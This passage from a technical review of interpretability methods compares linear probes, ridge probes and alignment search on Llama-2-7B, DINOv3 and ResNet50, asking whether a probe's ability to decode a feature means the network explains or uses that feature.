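| Network and method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, unpenalised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
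| Small transformer, alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, alignment search | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

In both networks, the unpenalised probe had the lowest probe loss, but changing the activation along its direction had almost no effect. In Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe and the alignment search roughly halved that loss, so even the best directions gave only partial control.

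Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalties with the lowest intervention loss, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary ridge probe would find a direction the network uses. But they used the interventions only to choose among about a dozen probes, each trained purely to decode, so it is informative that one of these probes lay within 30 degrees of the alignment-search result in each network.

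Much of the problem in Llama-2-7B shows up on held-out data. After training on 80 per cent of the prompts, the unpenalised probe had a loss of 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Ordinary overfitting accounts for almost all of the unpenalised probe's gap. If the activations are normally distributed, fitting 4,096 weights to 6,400 examples should make the test loss about 7.7 times the training loss, and the measured ratio is about 7.6.

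The same calculation implies that an unpenalised probe with unlimited data would reach a loss of about 0.14, half that of the ridge probe. Some information about birth years therefore probably lies in directions that the ridge penalty suppresses. The covariances support this, because on a split sample 120 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year more than three standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce about 11.

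In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe also decoded well on held-out data, with a loss of 0.00043 compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe. Changing the activation along the unpenalised probe's directions still had almost no effect. The main experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise cannot explain its result either.

One component, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, accounted for 91.5 per cent of this probe's squared weight. Variation that small is probably rounding error. The probe took its input from the network's final normalisation step, and this kind of normalisation usually removes all variation along one direction. The probe therefore probably decodes mostly through its remaining weights.

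The interventions along the unpenalised probe's directions were also extremely small, because its weights are so large that a minute change in the activation changes its output. Activations typically vary about 20,000 times less along its directions than along the ridge probe's, so the network would need enormous weights to respond to such small changes. Networks can use low-variance features in less extreme cases, as those of Lampinen and colleagues did. Here, interventions along the other two methods' directions worked, so the network uses the observer's probabilities, but not through the directions the unpenalised probe found.

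Directions that have no effect alone could still matter in combination. To check this in Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues ran the alignment search within the 100 components with the most weight in the unpenalised probe, and found no effective direction. Those components hold only 35 per cent of the probe's squared weight, so the check was incomplete. In the small transformer, seven components held over 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the search also found no effective direction.

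The most effective direction is not necessarily the easiest to decode from. The alignment-search direction in Llama-2-7B gave a probe loss of 0.689 for a target with variance 1, so it explained only about 31 per cent of the variation in birth years. Both it and the ridge direction had far less variance than the top principal component. The ridge direction had a variance of 3.83, while the top component had 25,570, about 6,700 times as much, yet the ridge probe gave that component little weight. As the ridge penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the direction of covariance with the target, which can be very different from the direction of greatest variance.

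These experiments cover only one large language model and only continuous targets. Most probes in this field are classifiers, and the derivation does not yet extend to them.

### What random networks can decode

A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Each unit of a wide random network computes a different non-linear function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth target. Kutluozen and colleagues give a bound on the number of random features needed, which is proportional to the number of targets and inversely proportional to the squared error allowed.

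The test used small networks. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions turned two hidden numbers, each between −1 and 1, into the networks' inputs. In untrained copies of these networks, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the layer had about 100 units.

Reverse predictivity best distinguished trained from untrained networks. It is the share of the layer's variance that a linear map can predict from the hidden numbers. The table gives results for layers of 1,024 units. For the last column, the probe was trained on points near the centre of the square and predicted those further out.

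| Network | Probe R² | Reverse predictivity | Variance in the top two components | Probe R² outside its training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, strong weight penalty | 1.00 | 99% | over 99% | 1.00 |
| Trained, no weight penalty | 1.00 | 78% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 20% | 25% | 0.89 |

The variance in the top two components is the upper limit for the untrained network, which reaches about four fifths of it, so those components are mostly linear in the hidden numbers. The untrained network differs in having a large amount of variance outside those two components.

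Kutluozen and colleagues also measured spectral concentration. They took as many leading components as there were hidden numbers, rescaled them to equal variance, and calculated the average share of each component that the numbers could predict. The trained networks scored close to 1 at every width. Untrained networks scored 0.16 with four units, 0.31 with 64 and 0.71 with 1,024, so this measure distinguishes trained from untrained networks less clearly in wide layers.

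In the cartoon scenes with six objects, the same tests clearly separate DINOv3 from an untrained copy:

| Measure | DINOv3 | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² for the twelve position coordinates | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse predictivity | 19% | 2% |
| Reverse predictivity as a share of its upper limit | 31% | 4% |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The probe scores alone would understate how much training changed the layer. They also depend on the ridge penalty. With one fixed penalty for both networks, the untrained copy scored only 0.33, because its activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained network's. The scores in the table use a penalty tuned separately for each network.

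Even among trained models, a probe can decode positions better while the positions account for a smaller share of the variance. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, the probe's R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse predictivity fell from 26 to 17 per cent. Larger models may represent more about each picture, leaving a smaller share for the positions.

High reverse predictivity doesn't prove that a network has learned anything either. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, DINOv3 decoded the underlying factors better than its untrained copies did (R² of 0.42 against 0.16), but the factors predicted only 9 per cent of DINOv3's variance, compared with 61 per cent of the untrained copies'. On 3D Shapes, the factors could predict 84 per cent of the variance in the raw pixels, so a random network that stays close to its input will score highly. The comparison also depends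 on how researchers encode the factors. Changing the encoding reversed the sign of the difference between trained and untrained networks for two of the six pairs of model and benchmark.

### Measuring decodability, variance and use separately

It takes separate tests to establish whether a probe can decode a feature, how much of the activations' variance the feature explains, and whether the network uses it. Held-out accuracy on whitened inputs shows how well a linear probe can decode the feature. Predicting the activations from the feature shows how much of their variance it explains. Neither test shows whether the network uses the feature; that requires examining the output weights or intervening on the network.

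In the layer just before the output, a direction's effect on the class scores can be calculated directly from the weights. Moving the activation a distance t along a direction u changes the scores by tWu, where W is the matrix of output weights. In ResNet50, which has 2,048 units in this layer and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 directions at right angles to one another leave every score unchanged. One further direction raises all the scores equally, which doesn't change the softmax output.

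In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) compared this last direction with the layer's principal components on ImageNet photographs. It aligned most closely with the component of greatest variance, so some of the largest variation in the layer makes no difference to the ImageNet classification. The direction still carries information about the input. The components after the first 512 hold only 5 per cent of the variance, and Zöngür and colleagues used them to detect very unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of 0.72. Adding this direction raised the score to 0.91.

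To rank the components by their effect on the output, an experimenter could subtract the average score change across classes from Wu for each component, then multiply the length of the result by the component's standard deviation. Comparing that ranking with the eigenvalues would show whether ResNet50's trailing components matter to its own task. It would not settle whether the network uses CIFAR10 information, because ResNet50 has no outputs for the CIFAR10 classes.

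In earlier layers, testing whether the network uses what a probe decodes requires an intervention. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one in networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could decode many task variables, but removing the probes' directions changed the networks' behaviour about as little as removing random directions. As with the medical models, the same result could occur if the networks used these variables but encoded them redundantly.

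For a bottom-k probe, a better test is to swap all k coordinates between two inputs with different labels, leaving the top components in place. If the output moves towards the second input's answer, the network uses information in the bottom components. If it does not move, the experimenter can swap the top components instead. If the output then changes completely, the top components are enough to determine the answer. If neither swap has much effect but replacing the whole activation does, the two sets probably contain overlapping information, or the network combines them non-linearly.
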